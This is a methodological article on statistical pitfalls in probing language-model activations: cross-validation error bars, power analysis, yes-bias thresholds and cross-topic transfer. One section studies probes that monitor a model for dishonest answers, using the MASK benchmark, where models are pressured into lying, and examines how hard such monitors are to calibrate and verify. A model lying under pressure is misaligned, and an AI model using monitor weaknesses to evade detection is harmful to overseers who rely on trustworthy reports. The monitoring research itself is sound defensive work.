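Averaging over 50 random splits makes the accuracy estimate slightly more precise, but it makes the computed error bar far too small because the splits overlap heavily. With 100 samples, the error bar is ±2 points when it should be ±8. Even the measured accuracy of a fixed classifier that is right 75% of the time would vary by ±7 points on 100 new questions, and no method of splitting the data can do much better than that.

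Picking the best of several methods also inflates the measured accuracy more when the estimates have large errors. Varoquaux scrambled the labels of a brain-imaging dataset so that the true accuracy was 50%, then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. The best score was 52% with all 12 recording sessions and 71% with only four. He also found that published accuracies tend to be higher in smaller studies. This could be because journals prefer high scores, or because larger studies include more varied patients, who are harder to classify.

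The error bars are too narrow because they ignore correlations between the errors on different questions. If ρ is the average correlation between two errors and n is the number of questions, the variance of the cross-validated accuracy is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the usual estimate, so even a tiny ρ can matter. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, simulated 90 samples with 1,000 features, four of which carried signal, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate, which corresponds to a ρ of less than 0.02. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time.

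Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that one run of cross-validation can't provide an unbiased estimate of its own variance. Bates and colleagues instead estimate the width of the interval with a form of nested cross-validation. They set one fold aside, cross-validate on the rest, and compare the resulting error estimate with the error on the held-out fold. They average the squared difference over many random splits and subtract the part that comes from the small size of the outer fold. In the example with 90 samples, this reduced the miss rate to 13% or 14%. It used 200 random divisions into ten folds, or about 20,000 fits, which is practical for a linear probe.

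### Is it the accuracy of this probe?

A researcher who applies a probe to target questions wants to know how accurate that probe is. Bates and colleagues show that cross-validation instead mostly estimates the average accuracy of the probes that the same procedure would produce from other datasets of the same size. They prove this for ordinary linear regression, where the estimate is no more informative about the fitted model's accuracy than an estimate from another dataset with the same features and fresh random errors in the outcomes. Their simulations with logistic regression show a weaker version of the same tendency, and adding a penalty makes the estimate track the fitted model's accuracy slightly.

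So if 100 questions happen to give a poor direction, the cross-validated accuracy may not reveal it. Individual probes can differ a lot. The directions of Jalal-Kamali's ridge probes, for example, barely agreed between two halves of the data. Testing one finished probe on held-out questions does measure that probe's accuracy, as long as the researcher doesn't refit it on all the data afterwards.

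### Choosing the number of questions in advance

A *power analysis* calculates how many questions a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a signal of a given size. For equal classes, the standard deviation of the AUC is close to 1/√(3n), where n is the total number of test questions. To detect a probe with a true AUC of A at the 5% level with 80% probability, Hai and Li's condition becomes

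n ≥ (1.645 + 0.842)² / (3 (A − 0.5)²) ≈ 2.06 / (A − 0.5)²

Their factor of 1.4 nearly doubles this for cross-validation.

| True AUC of the probe | Held-out questions | Questions for cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 824 | 1,616 |
| 0.60 | 206 | 404 |
| 0.70 | 52 | 101 |
| 0.80 | 23 | 45 |

The middle column leaves out the questions needed for training, whereas the last column includes them.

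A hundred known-answer questions are enough to detect an AUC of 0.70 fairly reliably. If the true AUC is 0.60, a hundred cross-validated questions will usually fail to detect it, and Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" instead of concluding that the model is unbiased.

The table also understates how many questions are needed to rule out a signal, because it uses the AUC of the fitted probe, and a probe fitted on few questions can be far worse than the best possible one. In Hai and Li's simulations, real probes needed a signal in 2 to 2.5 times as large a share of the items as their theory requires for an ideal probe. The required share falls with the square root of n, so a real probe needs roughly four to six times as many questions to detect a signal in the same share of items.

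### Easy items say little about hard ones

Audits for bias often use pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "man" or "woman". Probes classify these almost perfectly. In ordinary text, most sentences mention no such attribute. Hai and Li asked how the AUC depends on the share of sentences that do, which they call the *purity*, α.

Take a random sentence from each class. With probability α² both contain a marker word, with probability 2α(1 − α) only one does, and with probability (1 − α)² neither does. Suppose the marked sentences of the two classes form bell-shaped clusters whose centres are s standard deviations apart, and the neutral sentences form a cluster halfway between them. The best possible AUC is then

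α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. For large s both Φ terms are practically 1, and this *purity law* simplifies to 1 − (1 − α)²/2. The probe gets every pair right except those without a marker, where it can only guess. If 30% of the sentences contain a marker, the AUC cannot exceed 0.755, however clearly the model represents gender.

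Hai and Li tested this on BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2, with sentences about gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute, they wrote 340 pairs of marked sentences and 680 neutral ones with the same contexts, replacing the marker with "person" or "individual". They assigned the neutral sentences to classes at random. With marked sentences only, the AUC rounded to 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With 300 sentences, 30% of them marked, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, still significantly above chance in every case.

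Across nine levels of purity, the law predicted the AUC with a typical error of 0.015. This is weak evidence for the law because the estimated separations were all above 8, where the prediction no longer depends on the model. The agreement mainly confirms that no probe can sort sentences with random labels, which the experiment guaranteed.

The results with marked sentences only are more instructive for choosing known-answer questions. The separations ranged from about 8 to 40, yet every AUC was 1.000, because any separation above 4 gives an AUC of at least 0.997. Two probes with separations of 5 and 40 on easy questions would therefore both look perfect. On harder questions where the separation is a fifth as large, the first would have an AUC of 0.76 and the second would still look perfect. A question set can only distinguish these probes if it includes questions hard enough for one of them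 to get wrong.

When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their template sentences, the separation fell by about half or more in most cases. For gender in Qwen, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8, and the AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.984.

Items that seem to contain no signal may still contain some. Hai and Li took 160 of the neutral sentences about professions and labelled them by whether men or women dominate the profession. Gender probes trained only on marked sentences predicted these labels with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.87. So the purity law doesn't hold as it stands in natural text, where labels may follow such stereotypes. When Hai and Li made the labels of neutral sentences agree with the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC stayed at 0.64 or above even when hardly any sentences were marked.

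Switching to a more flexible classifier did not strengthen weak results. In 72 comparisons with 300 sentences each, the linear probe gave a significant result 69 times, a small neural network 53 times and a support vector machine with curved boundaries 46 times. The neural network and support vector machine fit more noise because they were more flexible.

### One to ten positive examples

Sometimes one kind of example is scarce and the other plentiful. A company that monitors a language model for dishonesty might have thousands of honest answers but only a few confirmed lies. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a probe can learn from 1 to 10 examples of the rare class (*positives*), and whether adding many examples of the common class (*negatives*) helps.

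In one task, probes used Gemma-2-9B's activations to detect spam emails, with 1,750 negatives. In the other, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations to detect dishonest answers, with 340 negatives. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's belief with a neutral question, then pressures the model to contradict it. For example, a prompt might mention a boss who insists on the wrong date for the Eiffel Tower.

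Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only items on which the model had the right answer. This separates dishonesty from ignorance, but it also removes difficult cases, so the scores may not apply to emails or questions that are hard for the model.

They compared training on all the negatives with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives, for 13 types of probe. Most were linear probes on activations or on sparse-autoencoder latents, and they differed in how they combined the tokens. When the classes were unequal in size, they weighted the examples in the linear fits so that both classes counted equally. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive would count as much as 350 negatives.

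The table shows the average change from using all the negatives, for the five probe types with the highest AUC. *Recall* is the share of positives that the probe catches, here with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of negatives.

| Test data | Training positives | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
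| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The difference-of-means probe is a simple case that shows why extra negatives help. The variance of the noise in its direction is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ for n₁ positives and n₀ negatives. This is 0.40 with 5 positives and 5 negatives, and 0.20 with 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, the same as with 10 of each. Adding negatives therefore helps at most as much as doubling the balanced set. Logistic regression can gain more because it also uses the negatives to estimate which directions vary for irrelevant reasons. With 50 positives, the direction is already fairly precise, so extra negatives help little.

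The advantage mostly disappeared when Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes to text messages. The probes may have learned from the additional negatives what ordinary emails look like, which is little help with text messages. Extra negatives are safest when they resemble the material the probe will later classify.

### Settings chosen in advance

With only three positive examples, holding one out to tune the probe would leave two for training. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore fixed the settings before the main experiments. They used the same ridge penalty for all linear probes on activations, and the 1,024 latents with the largest mean difference for probes on latents. For Gemma they used layer 20, which Kantamneni and colleagues had found to work best for ordinary probes.

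Settings fixed in advance cause no selection bias, but they may suit the task poorly. Tyagi and Heimersheim also report results with tuned penalties, but they tuned these on a separate balanced set and did not count its positives in the training total, so those results require more than the stated handful of examples. The table above depends on one choice made afterwards, the selection of the five best types of probe. Someone with three positives could not reliably identify those five.

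The same scarcity makes it hard to check the finished probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure how well their probes worked because both tasks came with many more labelled positives, which they used for testing. With only three held-out positives, the AUC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard deviation of 0.17, even with unlimited negatives. A few examples may therefore be enough to build a useful probe but too few to verify its accuracy.

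### Synthetic examples

Another way to get more positive examples is to have a language model write them. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried this only for spam. They gave GPT-4o-mini the real spam emails in the training set, asked for new ones five at a time, and rejected any batch that contained a duplicate.

For the five best types of probe, adding one synthetic email for each real one worked best. This raised the AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Averaged over all 13 types, two synthetic emails for each real one worked best. Adding enough to bring the total to 10 or 20 times the number of real emails made the average result worse, especially when there were very few real ones. Probes based on latents continued to improve, but those that compared an activation with the average of each class became much worse, probably because near-identical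 emails pulled the average towards one style. People who read the generated emails found some of them very similar.

A synthetic email could be as useful as a real one, even though it contains no new observation of spam, because GPT-4o-mini was presumably trained on a great deal of spam and can draw on it. Its training data is less likely to include examples of a new kind of dishonesty. Tyagi and Heimersheim also point out that if the only system able to produce such examples is the one under suspicion, their quality is hard to check.

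Synthetic examples belong in the training set only, and cross-validation needs a grouped split that keeps each original with its imitations.

### A threshold with 1% false positives

A monitor that raises too many false alarms is useless, so its threshold usually has to meet a limit on the *false-positive rate*, the share of negatives it flags. Only the highest-scoring negatives determine the threshold for a 1% rate. With 50 negatives, 1% is half an example, and even a threshold set at the highest of their scores will on average flag about 2% of new negatives. With 100, the threshold depends on a single example.

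The table shows how far the true rate can be from 1%, whatever the distribution of scores.

| Held-out negatives | Position of the threshold | True false-positive rate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest score | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The threshold must be set using negatives that the probe was not trained on. An overfitted probe gives its training negatives unusually low scores, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new negatives. Checking an existing threshold also takes several hundred examples. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a researcher would have to test 299 new negatives without a single false alarm.

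Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives so that the class imbalance in the training data wouldn't distort the scores. But neither AUC nor recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends on the proportions of the test set. Testing on more negatives would have made the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate more precise, so their recall figures are probably less certain than their AUCs.

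Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high when dishonest answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dishonest and a probe catches 80% of the dishonest answers. Among a million answers, it would catch 80 of the 100 dishonest ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would make nearly half the flags correct if recall stayed the same, but setting the threshold with the same relative precision would take a hundred times as many labelled honest answers.

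## A model that always answers yes: correcting the threshold

A language model that can answer only YES or NO uses a threshold of zero: it answers YES whenever its logit margin is above zero. If all the margins are above zero, the model answers YES to every question, but the margins can still rank the questions well, as in the earlier example of eight invented questions. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba with 600 million parameters.

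They showed the model the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer in one word whether the conclusion followed. The 600 arguments came from 30 logical structures, each written out on 20 topics. Each argument supplied two questions, one with its valid conclusion and one with a single edit that made the conclusion invalid. Most of the edits (527) reversed the conclusion, for instance by negating it, and the rest swapped names or parts of the sentence. The labels are therefore exact, and nobody has to grade written answers.

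The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions. It also answered YES to 503 additional invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules, and changing the order of the two options made no difference. But its logit margin had an AUC of 0.887, and a logistic regression probe had an AUC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues tested the probe each time on a structure left out of its training data, and chose its layer by nested cross-validation.

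### Moving the threshold

The offset is the mean margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins, and it measures how far the threshold is from the data. For Qwen3-0.6B, the offset was 4.6. If the margins followed a bell curve, only about two in a million would fall below zero.

The correction is to answer YES when the margin exceeds a different threshold, τ. Villuri and colleagues fitted τ on 29 structures at a time and tested it on the 30th. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The fitted τ was 2.93, so a conclusion counted as valid only if YES received more than about 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO.

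How much a threshold can achieve depends on the ranking. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions form two equally wide bell curves and the classes are the same size, the best possible accuracy is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2 )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the margin's AUC of 0.887 this gives 80%, so the correction got about as much out of the margin as any threshold could. For the probe's 0.964 it gives 90%, and the probe's actual accuracy was 89.8%. The misplaced threshold therefore accounts for 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's written answers and the probe.

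With margins like these, placing the threshold at the median of 100 questions would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Villuri and colleagues also got 81.0% by using the median margin, which requires no labels. This worked because exactly half the conclusions were valid. Marks and Tegmark likewise assumed an even split when they set a threshold without labels.

Correcting a model's preference for certain answers goes back to *Calibrate Before Use*, by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021). They prompted GPT-3 with a few labelled film reviews and asked it to classify another as positive or negative. With one such prompt, it usually answered "Positive", but counting a review as positive only when that answer's probability exceeded 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. To find a correction without labels, they replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". In one example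 GPT-3 rated this 61.8% positive, where an unbiased classifier would give 50%. They then divided each answer's probability for the real review by its probability for the meaningless input and picked the answer with the larger result. With two possible answers, this is the same as using the logit margin for "N/A" as the threshold. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, depending on the task.

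On the logic questions, however, this method reached only 55.9%. The estimated threshold moved by two standard deviations depending on which meaningless input Villuri and colleagues used. The model's tendency to answer YES evidently depends on the input containing a real argument, so measuring it requires real questions.

### Worked examples and changes of wording

Putting worked examples in the prompt often improves a model's answers. Villuri and colleagues added four worked examples and measured the margins again on 1,120 questions. The offset dropped from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, but the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore helped mainly by moving the margins to the threshold, rather than by teaching the model the task. They also changed the order of the questions somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the old and new margins.

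Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added information.

The offset also depends on the wording of the question. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 configurations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), and it was at chance beyond an offset of about two standard deviations. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a large enough offset forces the same answer to every question. The more informative finding is that the AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy within each model, so the changes in wording mostly moved the threshold relative to the margins and had little effect on the ranking.

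A threshold fitted with one phrasing may therefore not suit another. When the researchers applied a threshold from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations. The known-answer questions used to fit a threshold should be phrased the same way as the target questions.

In the other 30 configurations, the model had to answer with an arbitrary letter, B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the margin of Qwen3-4B, a larger model, had an AUC of 0.03, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Moving the threshold cannot correct this, but reversing the sign of the margin can. Testing the margin on known-answer questions in the same format would reveal the need to reverse it.

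Qwen3-0.6B's preference for yes extends beyond these arguments. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who is "probably" coming to a party "might" come. On questions without a negation, Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97% of the invalid ones. Other models, such as Granite 3.2, leaned strongly towards no. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting a question into yes/no form changes models' answers in English, German and Polish.

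Hasan and colleagues measure each model's accuracy separately on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no, and use the lower of the two as its score. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. But a low score doesn't show whether a model cannot tell valid inferences from invalid ones or just has a misplaced threshold.

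### Larger models

The threshold was well placed in the larger Qwen3 models, although another problem appeared in the largest.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

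The 8B model's written answers scored worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as wrong. Reading the margin directly avoids this problem, and fitting a threshold then makes no real difference.

The probe still had a small advantage. Of the 82 questions the 4B model got wrong, the probe got 52 (63%) right. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have made about 30 errors on questions the model got right.

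The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before it was trained to follow instructions, so the training did not create it. The 4B model's offset was close to zero at that stage.

### Wrong threshold, wrong direction or no information

The logit margin is itself a linear readout. It equals u·h, where h is the final activation and u is the difference between the model's output weights for YES and for NO. A probe differs in that the researcher can choose its weights and its layer. When a model's answers are at chance level, comparing the AUC of the margin with that of the probe can therefore separate three possible causes:

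| Diagnosis | AUC of margin | AUC of probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Wrong direction | Near 0.5 | High | Read the activations with a probe |
| No information | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | None of these |

A misplaced threshold can be only part of the problem. For Qwen3-0.6B on the logic questions, the threshold was the main problem, but the margin also separated the two classes only 75% as well as the best direction that a probe found. In the 4B model, the margin and the probe's direction separated them equally well.

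To test whether the comparison could also detect missing information, Villuri and colleagues designed a maze task. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position was the correct answer to another question with the same number of moves, so a classifier that saw only the stated position had an AUC of 0.500.

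Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Hai and Li's formula puts the standard deviation of a chance-level AUC at 0.014 for 1,600 questions, or 0.020 with their correction for cross-validation, so the probe's AUC probably reflects a faint signal, though one too weak to be of much use. Villuri and colleagues' conclusion that there was no hidden answer to find is therefore slightly too strong. A linear probe could also miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly.

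On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than any on the logic questions. So the output contains nearly everything a probe can find on the logic questions, but not on a task the model can only partly do.

### What a probe has to beat

Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of a model's written answers unfairly favours the probe, because the researcher fits the probe's threshold to labelled questions but leaves the model's at zero. People often claim that a model has hidden knowledge when the probe is more accurate in this comparison. A fairer test also fits a threshold to the model's logit margin on the same training folds, then compares its accuracy with the probe's on the same test questions. For Qwen3-0.6B, this shrinks the accuracy gap from 40 percentage points to nine.

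In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues compared probes with the output probabilities of two older models, GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. They attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common in only one set, CREAK, on which GPT-J's answers were 50% accurate and the probe's were 71% accurate. Liu and colleagues did not fit a threshold to the outputs, so part of that gap may have the same cause as Qwen3-0.6B's. However, in *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024), calibration improved models' answers to questions about word meanings but left them less accurate than probes.

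A probe should also beat a classifier that sees only the text. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and fitted probes to predict whether each conclusion was correct. They also fitted a classifier to ten features of the visible answer, covering its length, format and completeness. When keyword overlap determined the labels, this classifier had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two stronger language models judged the answers instead, the classifier reached 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe 0.818. The classifier did well because the models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which can be recognized from the text alone.

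Even on the yes/no questions, the text of the conclusion explains part of the probe's success. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, so that the model could not check the logic, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Negated conclusions were easy to spot because they often sounded implausible. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This larger gap is better evidence that the activations reflect the logic.

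Other question sets have similar problems. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), six simple features such as length, hedging and the number of negations predicted which TruthfulQA answers were correct with an AUC of 0.715. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, fitted text classifiers to the data behind several well-known probing results. For probes that predict a user's age, gender, education or social status from a conversation, the text classifiers reached 92% to 98% accuracy, and the published probes reached 94% to 98%. The text classifiers were near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets of true and false statements, but reached 97% to 99% on two that compare numbers.

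To put such results on a common scale, Garg calculates

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the score from the text classifier and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, often taken as 1. A probe with 97% accuracy has a U of 0.94 if the text gives 50%, but only 0.4 if the text gives 95%. A U near zero doesn't show that the model lacks the information, since the model reads the same text. It means that the probe's score is not evidence that the model computes anything beyond the text's obvious cues.

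A probe can outperform output probabilities without outperforming a classifier that uses only the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that compared a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, before the answer appeared in either. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of pairs, compared with 52% for output probabilities combined with features of the question, and 75% for a classifier based on word frequencies in the same partial answers.

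Some probes do outperform text classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text classifiers. The probe's advantage also varies by model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for detecting flattery beat the text baseline by 0.03 to 0.08 AUC in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 0.01 to 0.03 in Gemma-3-12B. Differences that small could come from selection bias if the researcher reports the probe's best layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this when it subtracts the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's peak accuracy.

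### Does a threshold explain "Causal Tongue-Tie"?

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a gap that is harder to attribute to the threshold. They used 80 cause-and-effect questions from the CLadder benchmark with stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes were at least 96.9% accurate, while the models' yes/no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer supported by the story but fall back on common sense when they respond.

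Ding and Zhang do not report the AUC of the logit margin, but the share of yes answers provides a rough test. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, answered yes to all 80 questions, so a misplaced threshold could explain their results. Qwen2.5-7B answered yes to only 70%, and its balanced accuracy was 51%. If its margins had ranked the questions as well as Qwen3-0.6B's ranked the logic questions, its balanced accuracy would have been about 74%, even with a threshold that produced 70% yes answers. Chance error with 80 questions is only about five points. Qwen2.5-32B answered yes to 19%, and its balanced accuracy was 47%, while the same calculation predicts 67%. A misplaced threshold cannot fully explain these two models' results. Their margins seem to carry little information about the answers, which would suggest the wrong-direction diagnosis if the probes do detect the answer.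 Ding and Zhang say they are releasing the yes and no probabilities for every question, so others can calculate the AUC.

Their other experiments are less informative about the threshold. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between two causal directions labelled A and B, it was right on nearly every question, but in a yes/no version it was right on only 17.5%. The correct answer was always A in the first version and always yes in the second, so accuracy was just the share of A or yes answers. A shift in the threshold could change that share without changing what the model can distinguish. The model doesn't always choose A, since it did so only 37.5% of the time in another test where A was correct, but swapping the options would be a better check.

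Ding and Zhang also tried Platt scaling, which increased the number of yes answers. The margins separated their calibration questions perfectly, so the fitted slope became enormous. The cut-off that separated them was about −6.15 instead of zero, so a misplaced threshold may have been a large part of the problem in this version of the task. Ding and Zhang, however, dismiss the increase in yes answers as an artefact of moving the threshold.

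The probe and the written answers were probably not tested on the same task, either. The probe learnt to distinguish questions such as "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" from their reversals, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that this distinction partly coincides with the format of the question. On ordinary commonsense stories, the probe was already 98.8% accurate at layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that it may have needed little more than the wording. By contrast, the AUC for logical validity in Qwen3-0.6B was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and rose to about 0.95 only by layer 16. A probe fitted on one phrasing of the causal questions also averaged only 67% accuracy on other phrasings.

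Ding and Zhang therefore rely more on a stricter test, which uses six types of story to distinguish direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On this test, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's yes/no answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them to explain.

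## A probe trained on trivia and used on other subjects

Researchers often want to use a probe on subjects that its training questions did not cover. To test how well this works, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) trained a probe on trivia questions to predict whether a language model was about to answer correctly, then used it on questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and mathematics.

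The labels record whether the model answered each question correctly. The researchers showed the model a question, recorded the activation at the question's last token, and then let the model answer without random sampling. If the answer matched the reference answer, the label was yes. "I don't know" counted as wrong. All the questions were open-ended, so the model could rarely be right by luck.

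The researchers used a difference-of-means probe and measured scores from the midpoint between the two class averages. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

To choose a layer, they set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and ran three-fold cross-validation at every second layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the larger ones. The AUC was low in early layers and levelled off about halfway through the model. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They then fitted the direction on different trivia questions, so questions on other subjects did not influence the choice of layer or direction.

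Finding the direction took surprisingly little data. A probe trained on 160 trivia questions already worked fairly well, and one trained on 2,560 matched a probe trained on more than 48,000. These results are averages over ten random samples, so a single sample of 160 could do worse. The 160 also don't include the 10,000 questions used to choose the layer.

### Good on cities, near chance on word problems

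The table compares the probe with a classifier that uses only the question's text. The classifier is a logistic regression on an *embedding* of the question, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the wording. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained both the probe and the classifier on trivia. The ranges in the table cover the six models.

| Test questions | AUC of probe | AUC of text classifier |
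|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The probe did at least as well on cities as on trivia for most models, but was close to useless on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It worked well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the suggestion by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently is too broad. Unlike those questions, word problems take several steps, and whether the model gets them right may depend on steps it hasn't yet taken when the probe reads the activation.

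There was some signal on GSM8K, but in a different direction from the trivia probe's. A probe trained on GSM8K itself was 65% to 67% accurate, while the trivia probe was 50% accurate. These appear to be balanced accuracies, because Llama-3.1-8B solved only 13% of the problems, and a probe that always gave the same readout would have a plain accuracy of 13% or 87% rather than 50%.

The results for medals are also weaker than the paper describes. It calls the probe the strongest method on that set, but for Qwen-2.5-7B the text classifier had a higher AUC (0.622) than the probe (0.586).

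### Why cross-validation on trivia misses the failure

Cross-validation on TriviaQA estimates how well a probe will do on more trivia. Every fold contains the same mixture of subjects and phrasings, so the held-out questions don't test how the probe performs when that mixture changes. Collecting more trivia makes the estimate more precise, but it still applies only to trivia.

It can even recommend the wrong method. These are the AUCs of three methods trained to predict Llama-3.1-8B's success on trivia:

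| Method | Trivia | Cities | Birth years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees on text | 0.896 | 0.639 | 0.560 |
| Logistic regression on text | 0.852 | 0.663 | 0.630 |
| Difference-of-means probe | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 |

The ranking on trivia is reversed on the other two sets. Nested cross-validation would also have picked the decision trees, because it removes selection bias but still tests only on trivia.

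An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two independent features each have a standard deviation of 1. One carries a general signal and shifts by 0.5 in the direction of the right answer. The other carries a cue found only in trivia, such as a type of question that the model usually gets right, and shifts by 1. A difference-of-means probe gives the cue twice the weight of the signal and is 87% accurate on trivia. If the cue is pure noise on a new subject, accuracy falls to 59%, below the 69% that the general signal alone would give. If the cue points the other way, accuracy falls to 25%.

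### Holding out topics and templates

The remedy is to hold out a whole topic. If the questions cover six topics, the researcher trains the probe on five, tests it on the sixth, and repeats until each topic has been the test set. To test for dependence on wording, the researcher can do the same with templates, the fixed sentence patterns that many question sets use. Villuri and colleagues did this by testing their logic probe on an argument structure left out of training.

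The scores for each subject are more useful than their average. Llama-3.1-8B's trivia probe had an average AUC of 0.71 over the five new subjects, but its scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.86. Someone planning to use the probe on a seventh subject has only five results to go by, however many thousands of questions each is based on.

To measure transfer, the layer has to be chosen using only trivia, just as the weights are. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead chose the layer by its AUC on the new subject, the score for Llama-3.3-70B on simple arithmetic rose from 0.835 to 0.979. Another layer carried a better signal, but a researcher without arithmetic labels could not have known which one, so reporting 0.979 as the transfer score would be misleading.

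They also trained probes on each of the other question sets. The directions from the smaller sets often transferred poorly, and most were nearly perpendicular to each other, except those for cities and birth years. The trivia direction transferred best overall, probably because trivia questions are varied, which makes any one cue less useful. So if a researcher can get only a few hundred labels, spreading them over many subjects will probably work better than using them all on one.

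Switching datasets usually changes the topic, template and difficulty together, so a drop in AUC can't be attributed to any one of them. Separating their effects requires question sets that share a topic but differ in form. Results on a held-out topic also apply only to target questions that resemble it, which is a serious problem when the target questions have no known answers.

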